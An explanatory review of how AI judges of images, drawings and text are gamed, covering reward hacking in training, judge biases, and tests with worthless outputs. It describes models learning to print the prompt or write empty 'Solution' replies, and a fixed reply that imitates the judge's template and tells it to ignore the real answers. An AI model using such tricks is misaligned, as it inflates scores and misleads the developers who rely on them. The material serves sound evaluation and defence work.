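# How AI judges of creative work are gamed, and what can be done about it

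## What an AI judge of creative work does, and what it means to game one

An AI judge is a model prompted or trained to score or compare work by people or other models. When the work is pictures, games or drawings written as code, the judge is often a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers use the scores to rank systems, choose among candidate outputs and train new models. Gaming the judge means raising the score it gives without improving the quality that the score is meant to measure, whether or not anyone does so on purpose.

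In *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025) tried to get an image generator to draw "An analog clock showing exactly 4:45", the kind of request that generators often get wrong. Their search steered the generator towards pictures for which a VLM would answer yes to "Is the analog clock showing 4:45?" In one run, the VLM gave a high score to a picture of a clock that had the text "4:45" on its face but whose hands did not point to 4:45. The clock did in a sense show 4:45, but not in the way someone asking for an analog clock would want.

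Models that draw by writing code have learned the same trick. In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics), a format that describes a picture as a list of shapes. SVG can also include text, and the model learned to raise its score by printing the exact prompt onto the canvas. This happened especially when the score came from CLIP, an older model that turns pictures and captions into vectors and measures how close they are, so the SVG case is weaker evidence about VLM judges than the clock is.

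### Why a model does the judging

A program can check the answer to a sum, but it can't check a drawing of a fox in the same way. Ran, Zheng and colleagues point out in *RULER* (2026) that a single drawing instruction has countless valid renderings, so there is no true picture to compare with. Work like this, with many good answers and no reference answer, is called open-ended.

Older automatic measures get around the problem by inventing a reference answer and counting how much a response overlaps with it. *PROMETHEUS-VISION* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how this fails. A model's description of a Mona Lisa parody with a dachshund's head scored 0.37 on ROUGE-1, which counts the words shared with a reference text. The paper's vision-language model evaluator gave the same description 5 out of 5 for recognising the parody and making the right comparisons with the original.

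People could do the rating instead, but they are slow and expensive, and Lee and colleagues note that they have biases of their own. Lee and colleagues had nine annotators mark 45 items. For a larger test of 3,560 items, they replaced the annotators with GPT-4V, a commercial VLM, and measured agreement with its ratings instead. Training needs far more ratings. When training a model to copy a given picture, Rodriguez and colleagues sampled 64 attempts at each of 32 images per step, for 500 steps. That comes to about a million drawings in roughly three days, more than any panel of people could rate.

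### Four forms of judge

In pointwise scoring, the judge gives one output a mark on a scale. Rodriguez and colleagues prompted a VLM to give each drawing two marks from 0 to 5, one for how well it matches the description and one for how good it looks. The prompt included a line explaining what each mark means. Written criteria like these are called a rubric. Ran and colleagues have a strong language model write a new six-item rubric for every instruction, covering content, visual quality and style. A VLM then gives each item $k$ a mark $s_k$ between 0 and 1, and the total is the weighted average $\sum_k w_k s_k / \sum_k w_k$, where the weight $w_k$ reflects how much item $k$ matters.

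A second form asks the VLM a yes-or-no question and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. Before a VLM outputs a word, it computes a raw number, called a logit, for each possible next word. Sabour and colleagues subtract the logit of "No" from the logit of "Yes" and use the sigmoid function to convert the difference to a score between 0 and 1, so a difference of 0 gives 0.5 and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. The clock question was scored this way. Unlike a whole-number mark, this score changes slightly when the picture changes slightly, which makes it convenient for search but also lets a search approach an exploit in small steps.

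In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two outputs instead of rating each on a scale. Fang, Chen and colleagues, in *Creation-MMBench*, use this method for 765 creative tasks based on images, such as writing a short story from a photograph. GPT-4o compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model and chooses among five verdicts, from much better (+2) to much worse (−2). The final score is the average verdict multiplied by 50, so it ranges from −100 to +100. A score of 0 means the system is level with the baseline, which may be good or bad, and a terrible poem can still win if the other poem is worse.

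The last form is the preference model, which developers train on human choices between outputs to score how much people would like a new one. The Human Preference Score (HPS), for example, takes a picture and its caption and returns a number such as 0.25, which has no natural unit. Ran and colleagues tested nine systems on a set of illustration prompts, and their HPS values all fell between 0.215 and 0.266. Qwen3-32B came last by HPS but third when a VLM marked the drawings against a general rubric. Readers of a creative-work leaderboard should probably check first which kind of judge produced it.

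### Random error, steady bias and exploits

People use "the judge got it wrong" for three different things. A little notation keeps them apart. Write the score of an output $x$ as

$$s(x) = q(x) + b(x) + e$$

where $q(x)$ is the quality that the developer cares about, $b(x)$ is a steady bias that depends on features of the output, and $e$ is random error that changes from one call to the next. Nobody can observe $q$ directly for a drawing, so this is a way of thinking and not a way of measuring.

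Random error is the difference between two scores for the same picture. Hugging Face's *watercolour-grpo-judge-led*, a model that paints by writing code, learned partly from a pairwise judge. Hugging Face, the company that hosts much of the world's open machine-learning software, describes that judge as the noisiest part of the training signal, and has not tested whether it scores the same image consistently. Averaging repeated calls shrinks random error, though selection brings it back. Suppose a judge scores 100 equally good drawings with a typical error of one mark. The top score will lie about 2.5 marks above the true value, purely by luck. Score the winner again and it falls back. (If the developer sets the VLM to always output its likeliest answer, the second score will simply repeat the first, which hides the error without removing it.)

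Averaging repeated calls to a judge doesn't remove its bias. In pairwise comparisons, judges tend to favour an output because of its position, so Fang and colleagues run every comparison twice with the order swapped. This works because they knew which bias to look for. A judge can also fail to penalise a defect. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines models that score images for beauty, human preference and match with the prompt. Each has its own biases, and all of them fail to penalise structural artifacts, meaning malformed parts of the picture. Combining several judges can dilute the biases that differ between them, but it doesn't help with defects that they all miss.

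An exploit is an output, or a feature of outputs, found by optimizing for the score. The VLM in the clock example had a bias before anyone ran a search, because it already scored printed digits too highly. The search turned that bias into an exploit. Sabour and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. The picture may be an adversarial example, with patterns that mislead the VLM, or it may satisfy the literal question but not its intent, as the clock seems to do.

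Whether a feature is an exploit depends on the brief. For example, printed words belong on a poster. Some exploits are hard to see in any single output. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a generator that drifted towards photorealism during training, even for prompts that asked for a cartoon. To detect this drift, the method compares a picture with what the generator made from the same prompt before that training.

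The crudest exploits are trivial outputs, such as a blank image or a fixed reply, that make no real attempt at the task. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a checklist for detecting hacking in models that answer questions about images. The checklist counts a response as hacking if it ignores the image and gives a generic answer, or if it gives a short stock refusal when the reference answer is a normal one. It includes a warning that some refusals are legitimate. The checklist is a prompt for a vision-language model, so the detector is another AI judge and can also make mistakes. Before optimising anything, a developer can measure a judge's false-pass rate, which is the share of worthless outputs that the judge accepts or prefers to honest ones.

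### How a score gets optimised

The reward is the number that training or search is meant to increase, and here it comes wholly or partly from an AI judge. Developers often add a penalty term, which lowers the reward when a detector finds a known exploit or defect, such as garbled lettering that nobody requested. A gate is a harsher, pass-or-fail check that removes or sharply cuts the reward when the work fails it, for example because a drawing's code doesn't render.

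People can optimise a score by hand. An entrant in a contest with a public scorer can adjust the entry, run the scorer on each version and submit the one that scores highest. A developer who tries twenty prompts for a drawing model and ships the one with the highest average score is doing much the same thing, without meaning to cheat.

Search automates this. The simplest form is best-of-N, in which a program generates N outputs, scores them all and keeps the top one. It can work well. When Sabour and colleagues took the best of 256 pictures from the image generator FLUX.1 [dev], the average pass rate on a benchmark's criteria rose from 62% to 74%, as judged by a different VLM from the one that chose the pictures. But best-of-N can only choose among pictures that the generator already makes, so it finds an exploit only by chance. Their own method, which produced the clock, also follows the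 gradient of the reward, the direction in which a small change to the picture raises the score fastest. It can therefore reach pictures that the generator would hardly ever produce unaided.

Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself, whereas a search leaves it unchanged. The exploit can therefore become part of how the trained model draws, even on prompts not used in training.

A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Ran and colleagues and Rodriguez and colleagues both use, as does Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv*. The model produces a group of $G$ outputs for each prompt, and the judge scores each one. Each output's "advantage" measures how far its reward $R_i$ is above or below the group's average: $A_i = (R_i - \text{mean}) / (\text{std} + \epsilon)$, where std is the spread of rewards in the group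 and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. (Rodriguez and colleagues subtract the mean but skip the division.) Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with a cap that keeps each update small. Suppose four drawings score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. The mean is 0.4 and the spread is about 0.23, so the advantages are roughly −0.9, −0.4, −0.4 and +1.7. If the fourth drawing is the one with the prompt printed on it, this update makes the model more likely to print prompts. Only differences within the group count, so a bias that raises all four scores equally has no effect, and the dangerous biases are those that favour some outputs in the group over others.

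### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It gives developers a reason to expect trouble, but they can't use it to predict which exploit will appear or how soon. Optimizing for the measure can still produce real gains along the way, as the best-of-256 result shows.

The type of exploit seems to depend on both the judge and the generator. Ran and colleagues write that a model in training drifts towards whichever signal is easiest to inflate. That is plausible, but it is rarely obvious beforehand which signal that will be. When a generator that could use a text element was judged by CLIP score, it printed the prompt neatly. Some of the reward models in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* also encouraged lettering, but it was garbled and unrequested.

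How soon an exploit turns up depends a good deal on how many outputs the judge scores. If a generator produces a particular exploit once in 10,000 attempts, someone who keeps the best of 16 pictures per request would see it about once in 600 requests. In a training run with 2,048 outputs per step, the scale Rodriguez and colleagues used, it would appear about once every five steps at the start, and more often after each update that rewards it.

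## Choosing what to ask the judge, given what it can see

A developer who wants a VLM to judge drawings must first decide whether to ask for a mark, a set of yes/no answers, or a ranking. The choice depends on how the answer will be used. A rule like "publish anything that scores 4 or more" requires marks that mean the same thing from one brief to the next. Picking the best of 64 drawings of the same fox requires only a ranking. Working out why a drawing failed requires separate yes/no questions, because a mark of 3 out of 5 doesn't show that the fox's scarf is missing.

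The number of calls to the judge also matters. Marking 64 drawings takes 64 calls. Comparing every drawing with every other takes 2,016, or 4,032 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Comparing each drawing with one fixed baseline, in both orders, takes 128.

### Which defects the judge detects

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) compared several forms of judgement by damaging good outputs and checking whether the judges noticed. Its benchmark, Focus, starts from 600 questions about images and 750 briefs for pictures. Google's Gemini models produced a good answer or picture for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro then rewrote the text answers to include an error, or wrote instructions for an image model to edit the pictures. A cat might become a dog, or a coffee shop's sign might read "COEFEE". Human annotators discarded edits that had failed or were too obvious,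 which left 3,097 damaged outputs. They also kept 992 harmless edits, such as paraphrases, that shouldn't affect the judgement.

The four judges were the VLMs Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5. What counts as a miss depends on the form. With marks, the judge misses a defect if it gives the damaged output the same mark as the original. With pairs, it misses if it doesn't choose the original, so a tie counts as a miss. With a reference, it sees the original as a model answer and misses if it still gives the damaged output full marks. Some prompts also asked for separate verdicts on listed "axes", such as completeness or image quality. The ranges below run from the best judge to the worst.

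| What the judge gives | Defects missed in text about images | Defects missed in generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| One mark | 32–44% | 46–55% |
| A mark on each axis | 25–33% | 33–47% |
| A choice between two | 13–23% | 32–36% |
| A choice between two on each axis | 12–16% | 18–26% |
| A mark against a reference | 15–22% | 22–30% |

Generated pictures were harder to judge under every form. The judges did worst on errors of physical plausibility, such as a shadow that points towards the light or a glass that falls and doesn't break. They did best on errors of scene coherence, such as half-finished backgrounds or photorealistic people in a flat cartoon. In text about images, judges who marked one answer at a time most often missed wrong objects, colours and positions, and cultural or contextual slips. In one example, the answer called the strawberries on a table raspberries. Seeing the two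 answers side by side helped a lot with errors like these.

More reasoning didn't reliably help. Khan and colleagues found that the highest reasoning setting generally made judges worse at pairwise comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged pairs best overall, but it also wrote the errors, and Gemini models wrote the good outputs, so other developers have reason to be wary of that result.

These rates apply only to subtle defects, because the annotators removed the obvious ones. A separate test is needed to measure how often a judge passes blank canvases and other worthless outputs.

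### What a mark is worth

Focus also tested harmless edits, and the results make the marks look less reliable than the table does. When Gemini 3.1 Pro gave each generated picture a single mark, the mark changed for 54% of the damaged pictures and 45% of the harmlessly edited ones. A changed mark is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong with a picture, although the count treats rises and falls alike, so the marks are probably somewhat more informative than this suggests. Sometimes the judge mentioned the error in its written explanation but left the mark unchanged.

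Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, measured how far a mark can be from the one a person would give. They used conformal prediction, a way of turning a single prediction into an interval with a known hit rate. The judge marks a text answer about an image from 1 to 5. Instead of keeping only the mark, the method reads the log-probability that the judge assigned to each of the five marks. On half of the data, it uses those five numbers to predict the human mark $\hat{y}$, and then finds the error size $\hat{q}$ that about 90% of the predictions stay within. The interval for a new answer is

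$$[\hat{y} - \hat{q},\ \hat{y} + \hat{q}]$$

If the prediction is 3.4 and $\hat{q}$ is 1.5, the interval runs from 1.9 to 4.9. As long as new answers resemble the calibration data, at least 90% of such intervals will contain the human mark. That rate is an average over many answers and isn't guaranteed for any particular one. The main results use a variant in which the interval's width can differ between answers.

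The test covered 5,717 answers, each marked by one person, from 14 datasets. For LLaVA-Critic, a small VLM trained to be a judge, the average interval was 3.05 points wide, out of a possible 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better, at 2.85. The dataset made more difference than the judge. LLaVA-Critic's intervals averaged 2.08 on AesBench, which is about aesthetics, 3.08 on questions about charts and 3.50 on infographics. Even an interval of 2.08 could stretch from a mediocre 2 to a good 4.

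A ranking can still be accurate despite this because it doesn't depend on the distances between marks. For answers that people marked 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, LLaVA-Critic's average marks were about 2.7, 3.2, 3.8, 4.1 and 4.3. The averages are in the right order, but a range of four points has shrunk to about 1.6, and a pass mark of 3 would let through the average answer that a person marked 2. A developer could correct consistent shrinkage by stretching the scale back out. The intervals already allow for it, since the method learns from human marks, but they are still wide because the errors are also inconsistent.

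Some of the compression may come from the human annotators. An unusually harsh annotator who gives a decent answer a score of 1 makes the judge look too generous. Kumar and colleagues also tested LLaVA-Critic on Polaris, a set of image captions whose marks are averaged over several people, and the intervals narrowed to 0.68. But captioning is also a simpler and better-defined task, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better human marks.

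The paper's title slightly overstates how well the judge can rank. It fits the chart questions, where the judge's marks had their highest correlation with human marks across the 14 datasets (0.51), despite the wide intervals. But that correlation is calculated across answers to different questions, so it doesn't measure how well the judge chooses between two responses to one brief. On DiffusionDB, a collection of AI-generated pictures, the correlation was 0.09 and the average interval width was 3.41, so the judge could neither rank nor score. This is probably the dataset closest to AI art, though the judge was still marking text about the pictures. A developer who finds that a judge's marks are unreliable can't assume that its rankings are reliable.

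Compressing the judge's scores evenly into a narrower range does little harm to GRPO training, because the usual version divides advantages by the spread of rewards in the group. Ties are worse. If all four drawings in a group get a 4, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

### What a ranking is worth

In Focus, judges did better when comparing pairs than when marking works one at a time, and Khan and colleagues recommend pairs with axes as the most reliable set-up. That seems right for catching defects, but less clearly right for choosing between two good pieces of work. When the judges compared a picture with a harmlessly edited copy, they called a tie only 20–35% of the time, or 11–19% with axes, and otherwise picked a winner even though neither was better.

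The pairs in Focus are also unusual because the two pictures are almost identical, so the judge is looking for small differences. Two models' drawings of a fox differ everywhere, so the advantage the table shows for pairs may shrink on ordinary work.

Pairwise judges have another weakness when comparing texts about a picture, which *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) calls informativeness bias. In the paper's opening example, someone asks for the name of a park, but the photograph doesn't show the name. One answer admits this. The other gives a name and claims it is carved on a bench. The judge picks the second answer, even though the same model, asked the question directly, correctly replies that the name can't be determined from the image.

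To measure the bias, they had GPT-4o decide which of two answers was more informative, meaning more helpful, relevant, deep and detailed, without seeing the image or considering accuracy. They then split the pairs by whether people had preferred the more informative answer. The bias is the difference in the judge's accuracy between the two groups:

$$\text{bias} = \text{accuracy when the fuller answer is better} - \text{accuracy when it is worse}$$

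On a benchmark called MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they preferred the fuller answer and 26.3% when they didn't, a bias of 59 points. Random guessing would have scored 50% on both. GPT-4o's overall accuracy was still 66.5%, because people preferred the fuller answer in about two thirds of the pairs. When Zou and colleagues balanced the two kinds of pair, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%. An overall agreement figure can therefore hide this bias.

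Length explains only part of the bias. Among pairs of similar length, GPT-4o's bias was still 44.6 points, so telling a judge to ignore length won't be enough. GPT-4o's bias may be overstated because it also supplied the labels for informativeness, but Llama and LLaVA judges had biases above 50 points. These judges are all older than the ones in Focus, so current models may be better or worse.

In the proposed remedy, BIRCH, the judge first corrects both answers against the image, for example by changing an unsupported "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner". It then merges the corrected answers into one text and compares the original answers with that. BIRCH raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8%, and the gains across eight judges and two benchmarks ranged from about 2.6 to 9.8 points. BIRCH also roughly doubled the judging time for the one model that was timed. A simpler version,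 in which the judge writes its own answer and uses that as the reference, slightly lowered GPT-4o's accuracy because the judge rejected correct details that its own answer had left out.

BIRCH helps, but even with it, GPT-4o agreed with people only 45.3% of the time when the fuller answer was the worse one. BIRCH also suits factual descriptions better than fiction. In a short story based on a photograph, the invented details may be the best part, and a correction step could remove them from the anchor.

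Whether judges also prefer busy pictures is a separate question. Focus gives slight reason for optimism, because overcrowding falls under scene coherence, the category that judges handled best.

### Separate questions, and criteria for each brief

A list of yes/no questions is attractive because a person can check each answer. People are much less likely to disagree about "Is the scarf red?" than about "How good is this drawing, out of 5?" The developer can also use the answers to see what to fix.

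A checklist of yes/no questions has disadvantages that are easy to miss. The judge may accept a literal answer, as with the printed "4:45" on the clock. The list covers only what its author thought of, and few people can break down "funny" or "well composed" into yes/no questions. Adding up the answers can also hide a serious failure. A picture that gets nine small things right but leaves out the fox scores 9 out of 10. Questions about the absence of faults are particularly risky, because a blank canvas would pass them, having no garbled lettering or extra fingers.

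Khan and colleagues didn't test yes/no lists, and the nearest thing in Focus is the axes. Axes raise the detection rate for single marks, but a defect counts as detected if the mark changes on any relevant axis, so more axes mean more chances for a change. Harmless edits also changed the marks more often. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on generated pictures, the share of damaged pictures whose marks changed rose from 54% to 67%, and the share of harmless edits that changed the marks rose from 45% to 57%. The gap hardly changed, and the other three judges show much the same pattern. The gain from axes in pairs looks more solid, because the judge has to pick the undamaged picture and gets no credit for just changing a mark.

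Adding a general rubric without axes often made judging worse. One judge's miss rate on text answers rose from 42% to 48%. A generic description of a score of 4 doesn't specify what to look for in the particular picture being judged.

Creation-MMBench, by Fang and colleagues, takes the opposite approach. It has 765 test cases across 51 kinds of creative task, and each test case has its own criteria. Some criteria cover the general quality of the response, and others cover its consistency with the image. For a story based on a photograph of a foggy harbour, the first kind might cover the narrator's voice and the second whether the story keeps the fog. Separating the two makes sense given informativeness bias, because vivid prose then can't make up for getting the photograph wrong.

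Writing criteria like these takes work. Having a language model write them, as Ran and colleagues do, reduces that work, but somebody should still read a sample of the results. Task-specific criteria also make marks harder to compare between tasks, since 4 out of 5 for a harbour story and 4 out of 5 for a logo are based on different criteria. Fang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing each response with a baseline model's response to the same task. Whether the judge agrees with people about creativity still has to be checked separately.

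### How the work reaches the judge

All three forms assume that the judge uses the picture. Zou and colleagues tested this by removing it. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only one point, from 66.5% to 65.5%, and two of the six judges did slightly better without the picture. No judge lost more than about four points on either benchmark. A small drop doesn't prove that the judge ignored the picture, since the text alone may often be enough to tell which answer is better, but it does mean that the benchmark score is a poor measure of how well the judge interprets pictures.

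Layout can matter as well, especially for games and animations, where the judge usually sees a series of screenshots. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test called state-conditional invariance. The verdict $\hat{Y}$ should change when the underlying events $S$ change, but not when only their presentation $\Phi$ changes. The second requirement is written $\hat{Y} \perp \Phi \mid S$.

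Their judges watched a simulated agent move through simple grid worlds, fetching keys and opening doors, and had to say whether it succeeded. This isn't creative work, but the simulator provides the right answer to check the judges against. The judges saw 18 successful runs both as a single storyboard and as separate images. GPT-4o accepted 5 of the 18 from the storyboard and 14 from the separate images. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from none to 11, while Qwen3-8B fell from 12 to none.

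These results are tentative because eighteen runs is a small sample, the prompts for the two layouts were worded differently, and the difference between layouts wasn't statistically significant across all ten judges. Zhang and colleagues also reversed the display order of the frames, added visual noise, altered the style and gave the prompt a positive or negative slant. Some judges were more stable than others under these changes. Changes of order, noise and style corrected some wrong verdicts and made some right ones wrong, and none of the 180 individual comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The study supports checking for layout effects more strongly than it supports any particular layout.

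Consistent verdicts are little evidence that a judge can tell success from failure. GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict in both layouts every time because it accepted just one of the 18 successful runs in each. To test whether a judge can tell the two apart, the benchmark pairs each success with a run in which the agent takes the same actions in a slightly altered world and fails. Qwen3-235B accepted two thirds of the successes, but it never rejected the failure paired with a success it had accepted.

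Giving the judge better information helped more clearly. In a separate test on 98 pairs, GPT-5.4 got both halves right 46.9% of the time from pictures and 76.5% from the simulator's state. A developer judging games often has a log that could be used the same way. For an SVG, the judge could be given the source code, but the model being judged wrote that code and its comments, so it can include messages to the judge.

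### A procedure for choosing the form

1. Decide what the judgement is for. To choose among outputs for one brief, start with pairwise comparison, run each pair in both orders and allow ties. Use marks only if something depends on a pass mark or on comparing different briefs.
2. Before relying on marks, get several people to mark a sample and see how far the judge strays from their average. Do this separately for each kind of brief. Kumar and colleagues found their intervals held up with about 1,700 calibration examples, which is more than most small teams will have, but even fifty would probably reveal a judge that gives 3s to work people mark 1.
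3. Take the requirements that have a clear answer out of the overall judgement and turn them into yes/no questions for that brief. Let a program check whatever it can, such as whether the code renders.
4. Make one damaging edit and one harmless edit to each of a few dozen good outputs. Choose the form that best separates the two, even if another form misses fewer defects.
5. Run the judge without the picture, and then with the picture in a different layout. If the first barely changes the verdicts, or the second changes many of them, fix the input before adjusting the wording of the question.
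6. Give a person the defects that the judge still misses. For generated pictures, expect physical plausibility to be high on that list.

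## Testing the judge with worthless outputs

Before relying on a judge, a developer should measure its false-pass rate on several kinds of worthless output, such as empty canvases. A judge that occasionally misses a misplaced shadow may do little harm, but one that gives good marks to an empty canvas is much riskier, because a generator can easily produce an empty canvas for any brief.

### The test set

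| Output | How to make it | What a pass suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Blank or single-colour image | A white, a black and a grey canvas. For SVG, a valid file with no shapes in it | The judge doesn't check that anything is there, or the picture never reached it |
| Random shapes | Twenty or so shapes with random sizes, colours and positions | The judge gives credit for colour and detail, whatever they depict |
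| The brief written as text | The brief printed on a blank canvas, and again on top of a weak attempt | The judge treats a word as evidence that the picture shows the thing |
| One fixed output | The same attractive picture, such as a beach at sunset, for every brief | The judge rewards general quality and ignores the brief |
| Fluent nonsense | Ornate sentences that mean nothing. For pictures, a glossy abstract texture | The judge rewards style without sense |
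| Honest weak attempt | A small model's drawing, or a person's two-minute sketch | The judge can recognise a real attempt, which is the result to hope for |

The test includes a weak attempt because a judge that rejected everything would get a perfect result on the other five rows. The attempt should be bad but recognisable, like a lopsided fox in roughly the right colours, and a person should confirm that it is better than the worthless outputs.

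A worthless output can pass in two ways. It can reach the mark at which the developer would publish or accept the work, or it can score at least as well as the weak attempt at the same brief. The second matters for best-of-N and GRPO because they only compare outputs for the same brief. If blank canvases get a 2 and weak attempts get a 1, training will favour blank canvases, even though both score below a pass mark of 4. In pairwise comparison, a worthless output passes if it ties with the weak attempt, since a real attempt should beat it.

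The briefs should come from the judge's real job, except any that a worthless output would fairly answer, such as "a plain black square" or a text-only poster. The fixed picture should be attractive, because the judge might reject an ugly one for its looks rather than for ignoring the brief. The rendering code, output size and question should be the same as in real use.

### The brief printed on the picture

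Goh and colleagues found in 2021 that written words can mislead CLIP, and VLM judges have a similar weakness. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) printed the brief onto 500 pictures and asked nine VLMs to mark them from 0 to 5. The pictures, generated by DALL-E 3, showed people, animals, indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and illustrations. Many were made to depart from the brief, for instance by showing four flamingos instead of three. The judges were told to consider quality, coherence and relevance, so stray text across a picture should lower the mark, if it changes it at all.

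These are the average marks over all 500 pictures:

| Judge | Original picture | With the brief printed on it | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.63 | 1.71 | 0.08 |
| o3 | 1.59 | 1.67 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.81 | 1.91 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.55 | 2.76 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 1.28 | 1.53 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.40 | 2.67 | 0.27 |
| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | 3.13 | 3.77 | 0.64 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 3.86 | 4.68 | 0.82 |
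| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.34 | 2.16 | 0.82 |

The average mark rose for every judge on every type of picture. The rise was small for the best commercial models. A developer might reasonably ignore a tenth of a mark on a leaderboard, but a search or training run that compares outputs for one brief can still exploit a small, dependable advantage. Marks from the LLaVA models, which are small and open, rose enough for a poor picture to overtake a mediocre one. Percentages can make the effect look bigger than it is. GPT-4o's marks for indoor scenes rose by 44%, which was half a mark, from 1.14 to 1.64.

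Hwang and colleagues tried seven other manipulations. They brightened the picture, changed its mid-tones, added a black border, printed one keyword, printed the words "Reference Image", smoothed people's faces with a beauty filter, and drew boxes around the main objects. The boxes had the largest effect on some judges. They raised GPT-4o's marks for indoor scenes from 1.14 to 2.05, but slightly lowered Qwen's. The beauty filter raised five judges' marks and lowered four.

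Some of the smaller effects may be luck. For most manipulations, Hwang and colleagues tried several settings for each judge and type of picture, and kept whichever raised the average most. Among 16 levels of brightness, one will probably raise the average even if brightness makes no real difference. The effect of the printed brief is less likely to be luck, because they tried only five positions and the marks rose in all 45 combinations of judge and picture type.

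Changing the judge's prompt helped little unless the new prompt named the manipulation. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and outdoor scenes excluded, printing the brief raised marks by 5.8% under the standard prompt. The rise was 5.3% when the prompt told the judge to disregard superficial changes, and 6.0% when it asked the judge to reason step by step. It fell to 1.4% when the prompt named and defined the manipulation, but a developer can do that only for known exploits.

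Pairwise comparison didn't remove the problem either. Hwang and colleagues generated a second set of pictures from the same briefs and had GPT-4.1-mini compare the two sets. In four of the five picture types, the first set won no more often than the second. When they printed the brief on the first set's pictures, that set won more often in all four types.

All these pictures were attempts at the brief before anyone added text to them. The study therefore doesn't show how a judge would score a blank canvas with only the brief written on it, so the test set includes both that and a weak attempt with the text added. Comparing the same weak attempt with and without the text is the cleaner test, because only the text differs.

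### One reply for every prompt

The best-known test with a fixed output was done on text-only judges. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered a "null model" in three popular chatbot benchmarks, all judged by GPT-4. A null model gives the same reply to every instruction.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Null model | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
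| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Length-controlled win rate against GPT-4, on 805 instructions | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | Win rate against an earlier GPT-4, on 500 instructions | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | Average mark from 1 to 10, on 80 instructions | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The null model's reply won by imitating the template in which the judge reads the answers. Zheng and colleagues had first tried fixed replies that praised themselves or told the judge to choose them, but these won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval 2.0. The benchmark pastes each answer into a template with headings that mark where the instruction and the two answers begin. The successful reply copied those headings, told the judge to ignore the answers above, and supplied a fake instruction with two empty answers. GPT-4 apparently treated this fake comparison as the real one. Because the two answers were identical, it chose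 the first, which it tends to prefer, and the reply had arranged the labels so that this choice counted as a win. The labels also worked when the benchmark swapped the order.

That reply reached a length-controlled win rate of 76.8% by itself. Zheng and colleagues then added a string of odd-looking text, which raised the rate to 86.5%. They found the string by trying random changes and keeping those that increased the judge's preference for the reply. They ran this search on a separate, public set of instructions, so they didn't need access to the benchmark's questions.

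Correcting for one bias can reward outputs that the correction's designers did not anticipate. AlpacaEval 2.0 adjusts its win rates for length because judges tend to prefer long answers. The null model's reply was short, so the adjustment raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

A filter for improbable text didn't catch the reply that scored 76.8%, and keeping the judge's template secret didn't help much either. With the open model Llama-3-8B as the judge, Zheng and colleagues ran the search on reworded templates, and the resulting reply still won 92.1% of the time on the original template.

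An image judge is open to the same attack wherever the generator can pass it text, whether through lettering in the image, comments in an SVG file, or an accompanying title or artist's statement. If the judge sees such text, the test set should include one fixed output whose text copies the layout of the judge's form. A polite request for a high mark would be too easy a test, since such requests failed against GPT-4 but copying the form's layout worked.

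### Replies with nothing in them

The null model took some skill to make, but judges have also been fooled by a single colon. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training a language model with another model as the judge. The trained model's answers shrank to openings like "Solution" with nothing after them, and the judge marked these as correct.

They then tested ten empty replies on a range of text-only judges. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from three sets of mathematics problems and two sets of more general problems. Each judge received a question, the correct answer and a reply, and had to assess whether the reply matched the answer.

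| Judge | Average false-pass rate | Worst rate for one reply on one set of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Developers trained Omni-Judge and General-Verifier specifically to check answers, but both still accepted empty replies. Acceptance rates also varied widely around the averages, depending on the reply and the kind of question. General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" for 87.0% of the questions from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, but accepted "Solution" for only 0.1% of them. Claude 4 Sonnet's average across the ten replies was 0.7% on one of the general sets and 28.2% on AIME. A developer who had tried only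 one empty reply on one kind of question could easily have concluded that General-Verifier or Claude 4 Sonnet was reliable.

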